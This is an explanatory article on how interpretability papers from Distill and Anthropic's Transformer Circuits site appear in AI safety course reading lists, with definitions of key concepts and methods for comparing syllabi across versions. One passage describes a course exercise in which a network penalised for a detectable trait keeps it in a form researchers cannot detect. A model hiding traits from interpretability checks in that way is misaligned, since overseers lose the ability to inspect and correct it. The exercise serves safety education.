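# Distill and Transformer Circuits articles on AI safety reading lists

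## The articles and the courses that assign them

Distill was an online machine learning journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. Its articles included interactive diagrams, and many were about the inner workings of neural networks that recognise images. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, has published its research on a website called the *Transformer Circuits Thread* since December 2021. Most of the work on Anthropic's site, and much of Distill's, is mechanistic interpretability, research that aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it.

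Courses on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have used articles from both sites in their sessions on interpretability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, observed that the safety problems of language models matter more as the models grow and spread. They argued that interpretability, by showing researchers a model's internal structure, may help them deal with present problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models.

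### Five terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces a number called its activation. Weights determine how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers another's in the next layer. Training sets the weights. Because nobody writes them by hand, researchers have to work out what they compute.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. One neuron in an early layer activates when the image contains a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. Other neurons in the same family respond to the same curve at other angles, and together they cover the full range of angles. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted sum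 of the neurons in a layer, so a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. If *h* is the list of the layer's activations and *v* is the list of weights, the strength of the feature is the dot product *v · h*. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight in *v* is 1 and the rest are 0.

Olah and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that a neuron detects curves, and not something that merely tends to accompany them. They generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They also examined the photographs that activate it most and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated images, the neuron stopped firing and a curve detector for the next orientation started. The weights show how earlier neurons build the detector and how later neurons use it to detect circles and spirals, and a version with every weight set by hand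 behaves much like the original. They concede that they could have missed a rare second trigger.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable computation. For example, a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. It uses features from earlier layers to respond to wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top. The weights show this arrangement because each pair of connected neurons has a small grid of them, one for every relative position. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one when it occurs at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. A claim about a circuit can be tested and found wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a researcher edits the weights.

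In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a clean car neuron.

A layer with two neurons can represent three features along directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, a later layer that takes the dot product with each direction gets 1, −1/2 and −1/2. If it then sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, it recovers the right answer exactly. If the first two features are present together, it gets 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both come through at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is roughly the case for cars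 and dogs. The gain is much greater in larger layers, because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

Neurons that take part in several features, called polysemantic neurons, make a network harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

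Researchers undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In its usual form, it turns the activations *x* into a longer list *f* = ReLU(*Wx + b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* = *Df + c*. Training minimises the error |*x − x̂*|² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of *f*. The penalty drives most entries to zero, and each remaining entry should stand for one thing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports such features from an eight-layer language model, including one active on Hebrew text and one active on causes of death.

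The team compared these labels to a biologist's field notes. It had looked for features relevant to safety, so the published features are not a random sample. A deeper doubt comes from Anthropic's work on small networks that classify handwritten digits, where sparse autoencoders found features resembling templates for the different ways of drawing each digit. The researchers could not tell whether the networks used these templates or whether the method had only grouped similar images.

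An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one model output and how they influenced each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses one to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento." A graph of this kind holds only for a single prompt, whereas the car circuit describes a piece of the network that works on any image.

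Attribution dates back at least to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018), which estimates a neuron's effect on an output by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. The article adds that none of the available attribution methods was clearly right.

### From Distill to Anthropic's site

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research launched Distill publicly in March 2017, with Shan Carter, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan as editors-in-chief. The founders believed that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles suffered because academics did not count them as real publications. A journal would let their authors earn ordinary academic credit. The journal stayed small, which the editors defended on the grounds that an outstanding "bespoke" journal served the community through the quality of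 its articles, not their number (Distill, 2018).

On 2 July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break, which they might extend indefinitely. They explained that they no longer believed the theory on which the journal was founded, because liberal institutions took good online articles seriously wherever they appeared, while the journal's name did not sway conservative ones (Distill, 2021). Authors did not write more such articles because the format takes a lot of work and a rare combination of scientific and design skill. Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early submissions, and then had to accept or reject work they had helped to shape. Several burnt out. Papers already under review were exempt from the break, and two introductions to graph neural networks are listed above the notice on Distill's front page. The journal no longer accepts submissions.

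The editors thought that most articles of this kind would do better on their own websites, and some of the circuits research soon moved to one. Olah was at OpenAI when he published *Zoom In* in March 2020. In December 2021, now at Anthropic, he was a coauthor of the new site's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Anthropic explains there that the team would earlier have submitted to Distill, but built a website because the journal was on hiatus. The new team studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, rather than the image classifiers covered in Distill's circuits articles.

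The move from Distill to Transformer Circuits matters to course organisers because it changed how the articles are reviewed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) appeared in Distill and had three anonymous reviewers. Anthropic publishes its articles without journal review, although the site prints comments from outside readers, some of whom saw drafts. The site's texts also differ greatly in how firm their results are. The team asks readers of its periodic updates to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper, and a course organiser who assigns one should tell students this.

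### What the articles contain

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the earliest of the Distill articles covered here, explains a technique that the later ones rely on. The technique starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency patterns that activate the network but mean nothing to a person. Most of the skill is in choosing constraints that suppress these patterns, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step.

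*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines feature visualizations with attribution in interactive displays. A reader can see where the network detects floppy ears in a photograph of a labrador and how much they contribute to the label "labrador retriever". Because a layer has far too many neurons to inspect this way, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also grouped neurons that act together.

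In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made an overview of a whole layer of InceptionV1. They ran a million photographs through the model, took the activations from one random position in each, and laid these out on a flat map with similar ones close together. They then drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and turned each average into a picture. The map helps explain some odd errors, such as why adding a picture of a baseball can change the model's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

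*Zoom In* mainly sets out a research programme and gives little new experimental detail. It claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues openly acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim. The essay opened *Thread: Circuits*, a series of nine short articles that Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one, and most of the series covers individual families of them. Several articles are about curve detectors, and another is about neurons that respond where fine texture meets coarse.

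*Multimodal Neurons* examines CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and text. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The model is easy to fool because it mixes words and images in this way. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI showed that activating it with written symbols could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

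*A Mathematical Framework* uses algebra in place of the earlier pictures. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers of at most two layers, stripped down to their attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They rewrote each model as a sum of separate paths from input to output. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which became the subject of the next paper, according to the Bau Lab's teaching notes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned Marta Kowalski, the head raises the probability of "Kowalski" after the next "Marta".

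*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* extends this to larger language models. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They pointed to a short phase of training in which the heads form and this ability improves abruptly. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only models and largely correlational for large models.

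Two texts from 2022 helped lead to sparse autoencoders. Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Just as an engineer trying to recover the source code must first find the variables, someone interpreting a network must find meaningful directions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published that September, studies tiny networks trained on artificial data. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew every feature in advance and could watch superposition appear as the features became rarer.

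*Towards Monosemanticity* then applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model and separated a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features, most of which people could interpret. For some months, it was unclear whether this would work on a model in practical use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in text in several languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used features to build attribution graphs, with case studies on how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, adds numbers or refuses a request.

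| Article | Published | Model studied | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 7 November 2017 | GoogLeNet (images) | Pictures of what a neuron responds to |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | 6 March 2018 | GoogLeNet (images) | Visualisation combined with attribution |
| *Activation Atlases* | 6 March 2019 | InceptionV1 (images) | Map of a layer's activations |
| *Zoom In* | 10 March 2020 | InceptionV1 (images) | Features, circuits, universality |
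| *Thread: Circuits* | March 2020 to April 2021 | Mainly InceptionV1 (images) | Studies of neuron families and weights |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | 4 March 2021 | CLIP (images and text) | Neurons for abstract concepts |
| *A Mathematical Framework* | 22 December 2021 | Transformers of up to two layers | Algebra of attention heads |
| *Induction Heads* | 8 March 2022 | Small and large language models | Mechanism of in-context learning |
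| *Interpretable Bases* | June 2022 | None (essay) | Why meaningful directions matter |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | Tiny networks, artificial data | When superposition arises |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | One-layer language model | Sparse autoencoders |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoders at scale |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs |

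### Four kinds of reading list

Among AI safety groups, a fellowship is a part-time discussion course, not a paid research post. Students or working professionals, most of them new to the subject, meet in small groups with a facilitator, typically once a week for about two months. They usually have at most a few hours a week for reading, and interpretability is one of many topics. Some student groups read during the meeting, which leaves time for perhaps one article of moderate length.

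Bootcamps take people who can already program and want to do technical research. They run full-time for several weeks, but participants spend most of each day writing code, so the reading has to fit around the exercises. Bootcamps can assign articles that would be far too hard for a weekly discussion group, because participants go on to rebuild part of what the articles describe.

A self-study list has no meetings and often no fixed end. Researchers and organisations publish these lists for people who work alone, from curious students to engineers considering a change of field. The compiler can make the list as long as they like, so thirty papers on it may amount to less assigned reading than three in a fellowship.

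Students take university courses for credit over a term of ten to fifteen weeks. Most are advanced undergraduates or graduate students in computer science, and many already know some machine learning. They have several hours a week outside class, so courses commonly assign one or two papers per meeting. Lists of all four kinds may separate core readings from optional ones.

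## How to compare reading lists

One course may have every participant read *Zoom In* for 35 minutes, while another lists it among twenty optional links. A comparison therefore has to record whether each reading is required and how much time the course allots to it, as well as its title. It also has to establish which run of a course each list belongs to.

Researchers have studied reading lists in other fields. *What can a course syllabus tell us about the big questions* (Meibauer and Phull, 2019) draws on a project about gender bias in International Relations reading lists, and argues that scholars of higher education overlook syllabi as a primary source. *Have We Reached Consensus?* (Abad, Ortiz-Holguin and Boza, 2020), a closer model from computer science, compares 51 syllabi for courses on distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many connected machines. The non-profit Open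 Syllabus counts how often university courses assign each of several million titles.

### Finding and recording the versions

The first step is to find versions of each list that belong to a known run of the course. Official pages are a poor archive because organisers overwrite them. MAIA, MIT's AI safety student group, changed the heading of its course page, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from "Spring 2026 Curriculum" to "Summer 2026 Curriculum", and also renamed the session on AI progress. Stanford (2024) warned students in its AI safety course, CS120, that readings could change during the term and asked them to check the website instead of relying on a copy.

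Older versions often survive elsewhere. Organisers sometimes paste a whole curriculum into a forum post. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, for example, has an early version of a widely used course. Participants also keep records, such as *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023), which preserves one run's materials and gives a time for each week (about 95 minutes for Week 1). It helps to save a copy of everything, as Abad and colleagues did with the web pages and PDFs behind their dataset.

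An undated version of a list can be no older than its newest reading. For example, Columbia University Effective Altruism's undated syllabus for an AI safety reading group includes articles from 2022, so this version dates from 2022 or later.

Next, record four things about each article:

- **Status.** Note whether the article is core or optional. Abad and colleagues kept required and optional papers in separate columns.
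- **Position.** Note the week and the place within it. The order on the page may not be the order of reading. CUEA's list has a group of texts to read before the Week 4 meeting and puts *Zoom In* after that group, apparently for reading in the meeting itself.
- **Part assigned.** Copy any limit exactly, such as "up to the end of section 3".
- **Minutes.** Use the organiser's figure and leave out time for discussion. If there is no figure, leave the field blank.

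A second person should code the lists independently. When Abad and colleagues did this for the topics in their syllabi, the two coders disagreed on 2.3% of the classifications. Resolving these disagreements still changed the shares of half of the 16 topic categories by one or two percentage points.

### Measures

Suppose a comparison covers *N* lists, of which *c* include an article as core reading and *o* include it as optional reading. The share of lists that include the article is (*c* + *o*)/*N*, and the share that include it as core reading is *c*/*N*. The article's share of reading time on one list is the minutes allotted to it divided by the minutes allotted to all core readings, either in that session or in the whole course.

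*N* should exclude lists older than the article, since nobody could have assigned *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2021. It should include lists with no interpretability session, because leaving out the subject is also a decision to leave out its articles. Each course should contribute only one version of its list per period, or courses with more archived versions will be overrepresented.

The average share of reading time is the mean of the shares calculated separately for each list. If an article takes up 30 of 60 minutes on one list and 30 of 300 on another, its shares are 50% and 10%, and their mean is 30%. Pooling the minutes gives 60 of 360, or 17%, because the longer list counts for more.

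Counting titles can also hide a popular subject. Abad and colleagues found that the CAP theorem, a well-known result about distributed databases, was missing from their table of common papers. Five syllabi covered it, but they used three different papers, none of which met the table's threshold of three syllabi. Similarly, a course may still teach superposition after dropping *Toy Models* if the organisers now use a video instead.

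Organisers demote an article when they move it from core to optional in a later version of the same list, and drop it when they leave it out of a later version. "The same list" means the same course under the same organisers, or a successor that they describe as its continuation. A difference between two courses at one university is therefore neither a demotion nor a drop.

Some cases need a rule in advance. If a list used to assign the full text of an article and now assigns an excerpt, the article is still core, and the column for the part assigned should show the change. An article that moves to another week is still present, so it counts as dropped only if it appears nowhere in the document. If the organisers remove the entire interpretability session, its articles count as dropped, but the record should give the reason, because the organisers may have had no objection to the articles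 themselves.

### A worked example

*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) is a Google document with an optional Week 0 on machine learning, eight weekly sessions and an optional research project afterwards. Week 4, on mechanistic interpretability, has three core readings and four optional "further" readings. Two of the optional papers are from neither Distill nor Transformer Circuits: *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and *Interpretability in the Wild*, which describes a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* is from Anthropic's site.

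| Position in Week 4 | Article | Publication | Part assigned | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | *Zoom In* | Distill | No limit given | 35 |
| Core 2 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Transformer Circuits | To the end of section 3 | 30 |
| Core 3 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits | No limit given | 30 |
| Optional 1 | *Multimodal Neurons* | Distill | No limit given | 35 |
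| Optional 2 | *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* | Other | No limit given | 35 |
| Optional 3 | *Interpretability in the Wild* | Other | No limit given | 30 |
| Optional 4 | *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* | Transformer Circuits | No limit given | 30 |

The core readings take 95 minutes. Distill articles take up 35 of those minutes (37%) and Transformer Circuits articles take up 60 (63%). The optional readings add 130 minutes, for a total of 225. Five of the seven titles come from the two publications, and Distill accounts for 31% of the total time and Transformer Circuits for 40%.

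In a comparison of several lists, this document adds one to *c* for each of the three core articles and one to *o* each for *Multimodal Neurons* and the double descent paper. It also adds one to *N* for every article it leaves out, such as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

The two publications have a much smaller share of the whole course, because no other week contains an article from either. They account for 95 of the 575 minutes of core reading listed across the eight weeks, or 17%. Four core entries have no listed time, so the true share must be lower.

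The reading times are rough estimates, so a five-minute difference between two lists means little. For example, a paper on testing whether language models can act autonomously is a core reading in both Week 7 and Week 8, listed at 10 minutes in one week and 25 in the other.

### Whose document it is

No organisation's name appears on the document. The best candidate is the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC). On its *Technical Fellowship* page, CAIAC invited applications for an eight-week course in spring 2025 and referred applicants to a Week 0 of introductory materials. Its groups meet for two hours and have no work outside meetings, which would explain why the anonymous list gives some texts one time for reading and another for discussion.

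A fellow's published notes on Columbia's autumn 2025 run are better evidence. *CAIAC Papers Week 1* (2025) covers six of the eight core readings in the anonymous list's Week 1, with the same section limits on two of them. *CAIAC Papers Week 2* (2025) covers all three core readings for that week, with the same section limit on one. The next four weeks have the same subjects in the same order in both. However, the two texts in *CAIAC Papers Week 8* (2025), the last session, are not on the anonymous list.

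This does not prove that the document is Columbia's, because the club may have taken its readings from another group. The club's description of its fellowship is nearly identical to that of the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST). If the club borrowed the description, it could have borrowed the curriculum too. The document might then be Harvard's, or belong to a third group that worked from the same source.

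Two other courses are easier to rule out. Northwestern University's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) lasted six weeks rather than eight. CASI's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University, lasted eight weeks but covered interpretability after scalable oversight and control, whereas the anonymous list puts it before both.

The document's owner therefore remains unknown. The document can count as one eight-week list, but not as the earlier list in a study of changes at Columbia. *CAIAC Papers Week 4* (2025) discusses *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* but not *Zoom In*. The fellow wrote of "the two papers we examined", so the group may well have skipped *Zoom In*, but the notes don't show whether it was still on Columbia's list, or whether it was core or optional. The correct entry for *Zoom In* is therefore "unknown" rather than "dropped".

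### Errors that distort the counts

Organisers borrow from each other, so five lists that agree may reflect one person's choice. Some acknowledge the borrowing. TAISI's *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025), from Toronto, carries a note that it is almost a copy of a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted its policy curriculum from Harvard's and added its own material. Abad and colleagues call the resulting problem "reinforcement bias". One syllabus in their sample, from the University of California, Los Angeles, credited courses at four other universities, three of which were also in the sample.

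Small details reveal unacknowledged copying. The Week 2 introduction in CUEA's syllabus starts with the same sentence as the corresponding week in the AGI safety fundamentals post. Identical section limits and times are also signs of copying. CUEA and the anonymous list both allot 35 minutes to *Zoom In*, which could be a coincidence, but a whole column of matching times would not be. The anonymous list also refers to a "Learn More" section that it does not have, probably because someone shortened a longer original.

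A sensible response is to group related lists into families and report the counts for both lists and families. Suppose that seven of ten lists include an article as core reading, and that five of those seven are one original and its four copies. The article is core on 70% of lists, but counting the five as one family makes it core in three of six families, or 50%. The first figure is a better guide to how many courses assigned the article, and the second to how many organisers chose it independently.

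The anonymous document has "Spring 2025" in its title, and somebody must have edited it on or after 26 April 2025, because Week 7 links to a Reddit post published that day. The post is about researchers who had secretly tested AI-generated comments on a discussion forum. Willison (2025) wrote about it on 26 April in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) confirms that the forum's moderators published it that Saturday.

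The run may have been over by then, depending on which group owns the document. According to CAIAC's *News* (2025), Columbia's facilitators held their end-of-semester dinner on 20 April, after eight weeks of discussions. If the document is Columbia's, this version postdates the run named in its title. But Northwestern's fellowship started on 21 April, so a spring list edited in late April is not necessarily out of date.

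A page can also be only partly updated, so a date in one part doesn't show when the rest was last updated. On a later version of its fellowship page, AISST invited applications for spring 2026, but the list of past runs still ended at autumn 2023.

A tally of titles counts excerpts as whole articles. The anonymous list assigns *Toy Models* only to the end of section 3, but a tally would give it the same weight as if the entire paper were assigned. Sometimes a list states no limit but allows too little time for the whole article. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 7,200 words in half an hour, and *Towards Monosemanticity* is far longer, so participants given 30 minutes for it can only skim it or read part of it. Comparing shares of reading time avoids this error if the shares are based on the minutes the organiser allots rather than the article's length.

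Surviving public lists may not be a fair sample, because they come from organisers who were willing to publish them and whose pages still work. Abad and colleagues searched in English among highly ranked universities, and they expected their sample to favour English-speaking countries and instructors comfortable sharing their syllabi. Almost half of their 51 syllabi came from the United States, and they did not claim that the sample was representative.

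*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) relies on an archive to which most instructors upload syllabi voluntarily. Its sample contains 1,449 of the 15,624 courses in the university's full catalogue. Because the university keeps enrolment records for every course, with or without a syllabus, the study can compare the sample with the rest. AI safety fellowships have no such catalogue, so a percentage for them can only be a share of the lists found, not of all the courses that took place.

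A large collection of syllabi can still be unrepresentative. Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation* gives a total of 32.9 million syllabi, about three quarters of them from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Open Syllabus estimates that it has around 6% of US courses, and it does not know how representative they are. *Course-Skill Atlas* (2024) used about 3.2 million of the collection's syllabi, all from US colleges and universities, to study the skills that courses teach. It describes a mixture of sources: university repositories, web crawls, the Internet Archive and donations.

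Open Syllabus has further gaps for Distill and Transformer Circuits. It collects mainly from university websites, but student groups often keep their lists in Google documents or on Notion. Its software matches a reading's title and author's surname against library and research catalogues, which may lack articles that exist only on a website. The anonymous list misspells the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity* as "Briken" and gives two videos as bare links. Software may fail to identify these readings, even though a person could. Open Syllabus also counts suggested readings the same way as required ones, so its public rankings don't show what share of courses treat an article as core. About one in ten of its dates is wrong, so it is risky to infer a change over time from only a few syllabi.

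**A reading list shows what organisers assigned, not who finished the reading.** It also rarely shows how many people took part. Open Syllabus has no enrolment figures and counts a seminar and a massive online course the same way. Participants' notes are better evidence of reading, but only for the person who wrote them. Columbia's fellow wrote detailed comments on *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, but these do not show how much the rest of the group read.

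## The AI Safety Fundamentals course, version by version

Richard Ngo compiled the first version of this course in early 2021 for an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced him as an OpenAI researcher on governance and forecasting and a former DeepMind research engineer. BlueDot Impact grew out of the Cambridge group and took over the course, but still credited Ngo with the original design on its 2023 page, *AI Alignment*.

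Ngo's lists are titled AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person. BlueDot later called the course AI Alignment and ran it under the heading AI Safety Fundamentals. Its 2026 course is called Technical AI Safety.

*Zoom In* was core reading from early 2022 to the last version of the Alignment course. No other article from Distill or Transformer Circuits was core reading for as long, and none was core in 2026.

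### The 2021 lists

In November 2020 Ngo talked with Dewi Erwan, who later ran the course, about the state of AI safety in Cambridge. The only regular activity was a reading group that discussed one paper or blog post at a time. Its regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, and newcomers tended to leave because nobody gave them the background. Ngo offered to compile a curriculum.

Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried the course between January and March 2021. Ngo led one cohort of five, and Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, led the other. The organisers wanted these ten people to lead cohorts of their own later, which is probably one reason Ngo's choices reached so many other lists. Ngo assigned texts that researchers had already published, partly because he had no time to write many new ones.

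Ngo revised the list after this trial. The next round ran in July and August 2021, with 168 participants and about two hours of reading a week. The 83 people who answered the organisers' survey gave the readings an average of 7.5 out of 10. A few found them abstract and wanted more about current machine learning.

The best evidence for the 2021 readings is another organiser's adaptation of them, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which credits the Cambridge syllabus in its heading. Interpretability is in Week 7, "Other paradigms for safety work", which has three required readings:

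- *Embedded Agents*, on theoretical problems that arise when an AI system is part of the world it acts on
- *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary by Hubinger
- the first half of a paper on open-ended AI

The required readings cover Olah's reasons for studying interpretability, but *Zoom In*, which presents the research itself, is one of five optional readings.

The adaptation is undated but, judging by two of its readings, probably derives from the summer 2021 list. It includes an essay by Andrew Critch on "multipolar failure", which he published at the end of March 2021, as the first round was finishing. In Week 2 it also requires *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, which Ngo had made optional by the end of November.

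The adapted version has eight weeks, while the 2021 course had seven. Weeks 3 and 4 have the same introduction and exercises, so the adapter seems to have split one week into two. The adapter could also have moved *Zoom In* from required to optional, so its status in 2021 remains uncertain.

The programme's website did link to Distill articles by the autumn. For a course project in about October 2021, one participant wrote code that generates feature visualizations in about a minute on a laptop. One of the pictures clearly showed the same feature as OpenAI's published image for the same part of the network. In the write-up, the participant recommends the Distill articles by Olah's group to anyone using the programme's readings, but doesn't mention whether those articles were core readings.

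### Ngo's lists of 2022

In the January to March 2022 round, Ngo put *Zoom In* first among the core readings of Week 6, still titled "Other paradigms for safety work". He allotted 35 minutes to it. Hubinger's summary of Olah's views came next (25 minutes), followed by an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach (30 minutes) and *Embedded Agents* (25 minutes). The last two readings covered the institute's search for mathematical frameworks that describe how AI systems relate to their surroundings, and had nothing to do with interpretability.

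*Zoom In* took up 35 of the week's 115 minutes, or 30%. If the adapted list is accurate for 2021, Ngo had moved the article from optional to core. He published this list by the end of November 2021, about a month before the first Transformer Circuits paper came out.

CUEA's syllabus and the anonymous spring 2025 curriculum both give 35 minutes for *Zoom In*, a figure that probably comes from Ngo's older list.

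By late 2022, interpretability had its own week in the course. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* assigned five core readings for that week. The archived copy gives February 2023 as the start of the next cohort.

| Position in Week 6 | Article | Publication | Minutes | Share of 95 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Feature Visualization* | Distill | 20 | 21% |
| 2 | *Zoom In* | Distill | 35 | 37% |
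| 3 | *Interpretable Bases* | Transformer Circuits | 10 | 11% |
| 4 | *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (blog post) | Other | 10 | 11% |
| 5 | *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (to the end of section 2.1) | Other | 20 | 21% |

Distill articles account for 55 of the 95 minutes (58%), and the one Transformer Circuits essay brings the total for the two publications to 65 minutes, just over two thirds. Their share of the course's listed core reading time for Weeks 1 to 6 also grew, from about 6% in the early 2022 version to about 12% in the late 2022 version. Both figures are slightly too high because some of the core reading in Week 4 of each version has no listed time.

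Ngo explained the order in an introduction to the week. Participants were to start with techniques for visualizing what single neurons represent, then see how circuits build complex features out of simpler ones. The essay on interpretable bases added further intuitions, and the post on GPT showed that researchers could use interpretability to change a model's weights in meaningful ways. The chess paper came last, as an example of concept-based interpretability. This approach looks inside a network for concepts that people already have, in this case those of human chess players.

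The week's discussion questions relied even more on the two publications. Ngo asked whether participants were surprised by the claims in *Zoom In*, whether they believed them, and how they might be false. He also asked how convincing they found the comparison in *Interpretable Bases* between interpreting a network and reverse engineering a program. None of the questions was specifically about the GPT post or the chess paper.

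Participants had about two hours to prepare, and the readings left roughly 25 minutes of that for one of two exercises. One exercise starts from the hope that interpretability will let people supervise an AI system's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour. But if training penalises a trait that researchers can detect, the network may keep the trait in a form they can't detect. Participants had to design an experiment to find out whether this had happened. The other exercise, which compares research on artificial networks with research on brains, is also in the adapted 2021 list and stayed in the course longer than most of the readings around it.

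There were twelve optional readings. Ngo estimated 60 minutes for selected sections of *Toy Models of Superposition* and 90 minutes for *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Together, the two would have taken far longer than all five core readings. The optional readings also included *Thread: Circuits*, for which Ngo gave no time estimate, and Hubinger's summary of Olah's views, which had been a core reading in early 2022.

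### Conflicting evidence for 2023

BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability*, the unit page for the 2023 course, has five core readings with a total time of two hours:

1. *Zoom In*
2. *Toy Models of Superposition*
3. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*
4. *Discovering language model behaviors with model-written evaluations* (blog post)
5. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*

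A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations *h*. It estimates the probability that the input has some property as σ(*w · h + b*), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the estimates are accurate on new inputs, the layer contains information about the property, although the network may not use it. The strength of a feature is also calculated as *w · h*, but with a probe the researcher chooses the property in advance. The post on model-written evaluations covers using language models to write tests of other models' behaviour, so it is hardly about interpretability.

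Compared with Ngo's late 2022 list, this version moves *Toy Models* up to core, moves *Feature Visualization* and the chess paper down to optional, and drops *Interpretable Bases*. BlueDot Impact listed more reading time for interpretability than for the units around it, which were task decomposition (110 minutes), adversarial techniques (85), governance (94) and agent foundations (100).

A course participant's notes from March 2023, *AGISF*, cover *Feature Visualization* and then *Zoom In* for Week 6. The participant was "blown away by how cool distill.pub is", but didn't understand the passage on interpolating between neurons. The notes also give the car detector's layout, with windows above wheels, as an example of superposition. In *Zoom In*, superposition occurs only in the next layer. Organisers who assign the article could check that participants can distinguish the car detector's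 layout from superposition.

The facilitator's list in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* also starts with *Feature Visualization*, then *Zoom In*. It continues with *Toy Models*, linear probes, a paper on finding a model's latent knowledge, the chess paper and the paper on GPT. The facilitator marked *Toy Models* and the latent knowledge paper as "Advanced ML", and labelled an interview with Olah as a personal addition.

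The listed time suggests the advanced readings were extras or substitutes. The facilitator listed about 100 minutes for the week. By Ngo's earlier estimates, *Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In*, the chess paper and the GPT post take 85 minutes, which leaves 15 for linear probes. *Toy Models* alone would have taken another 60.

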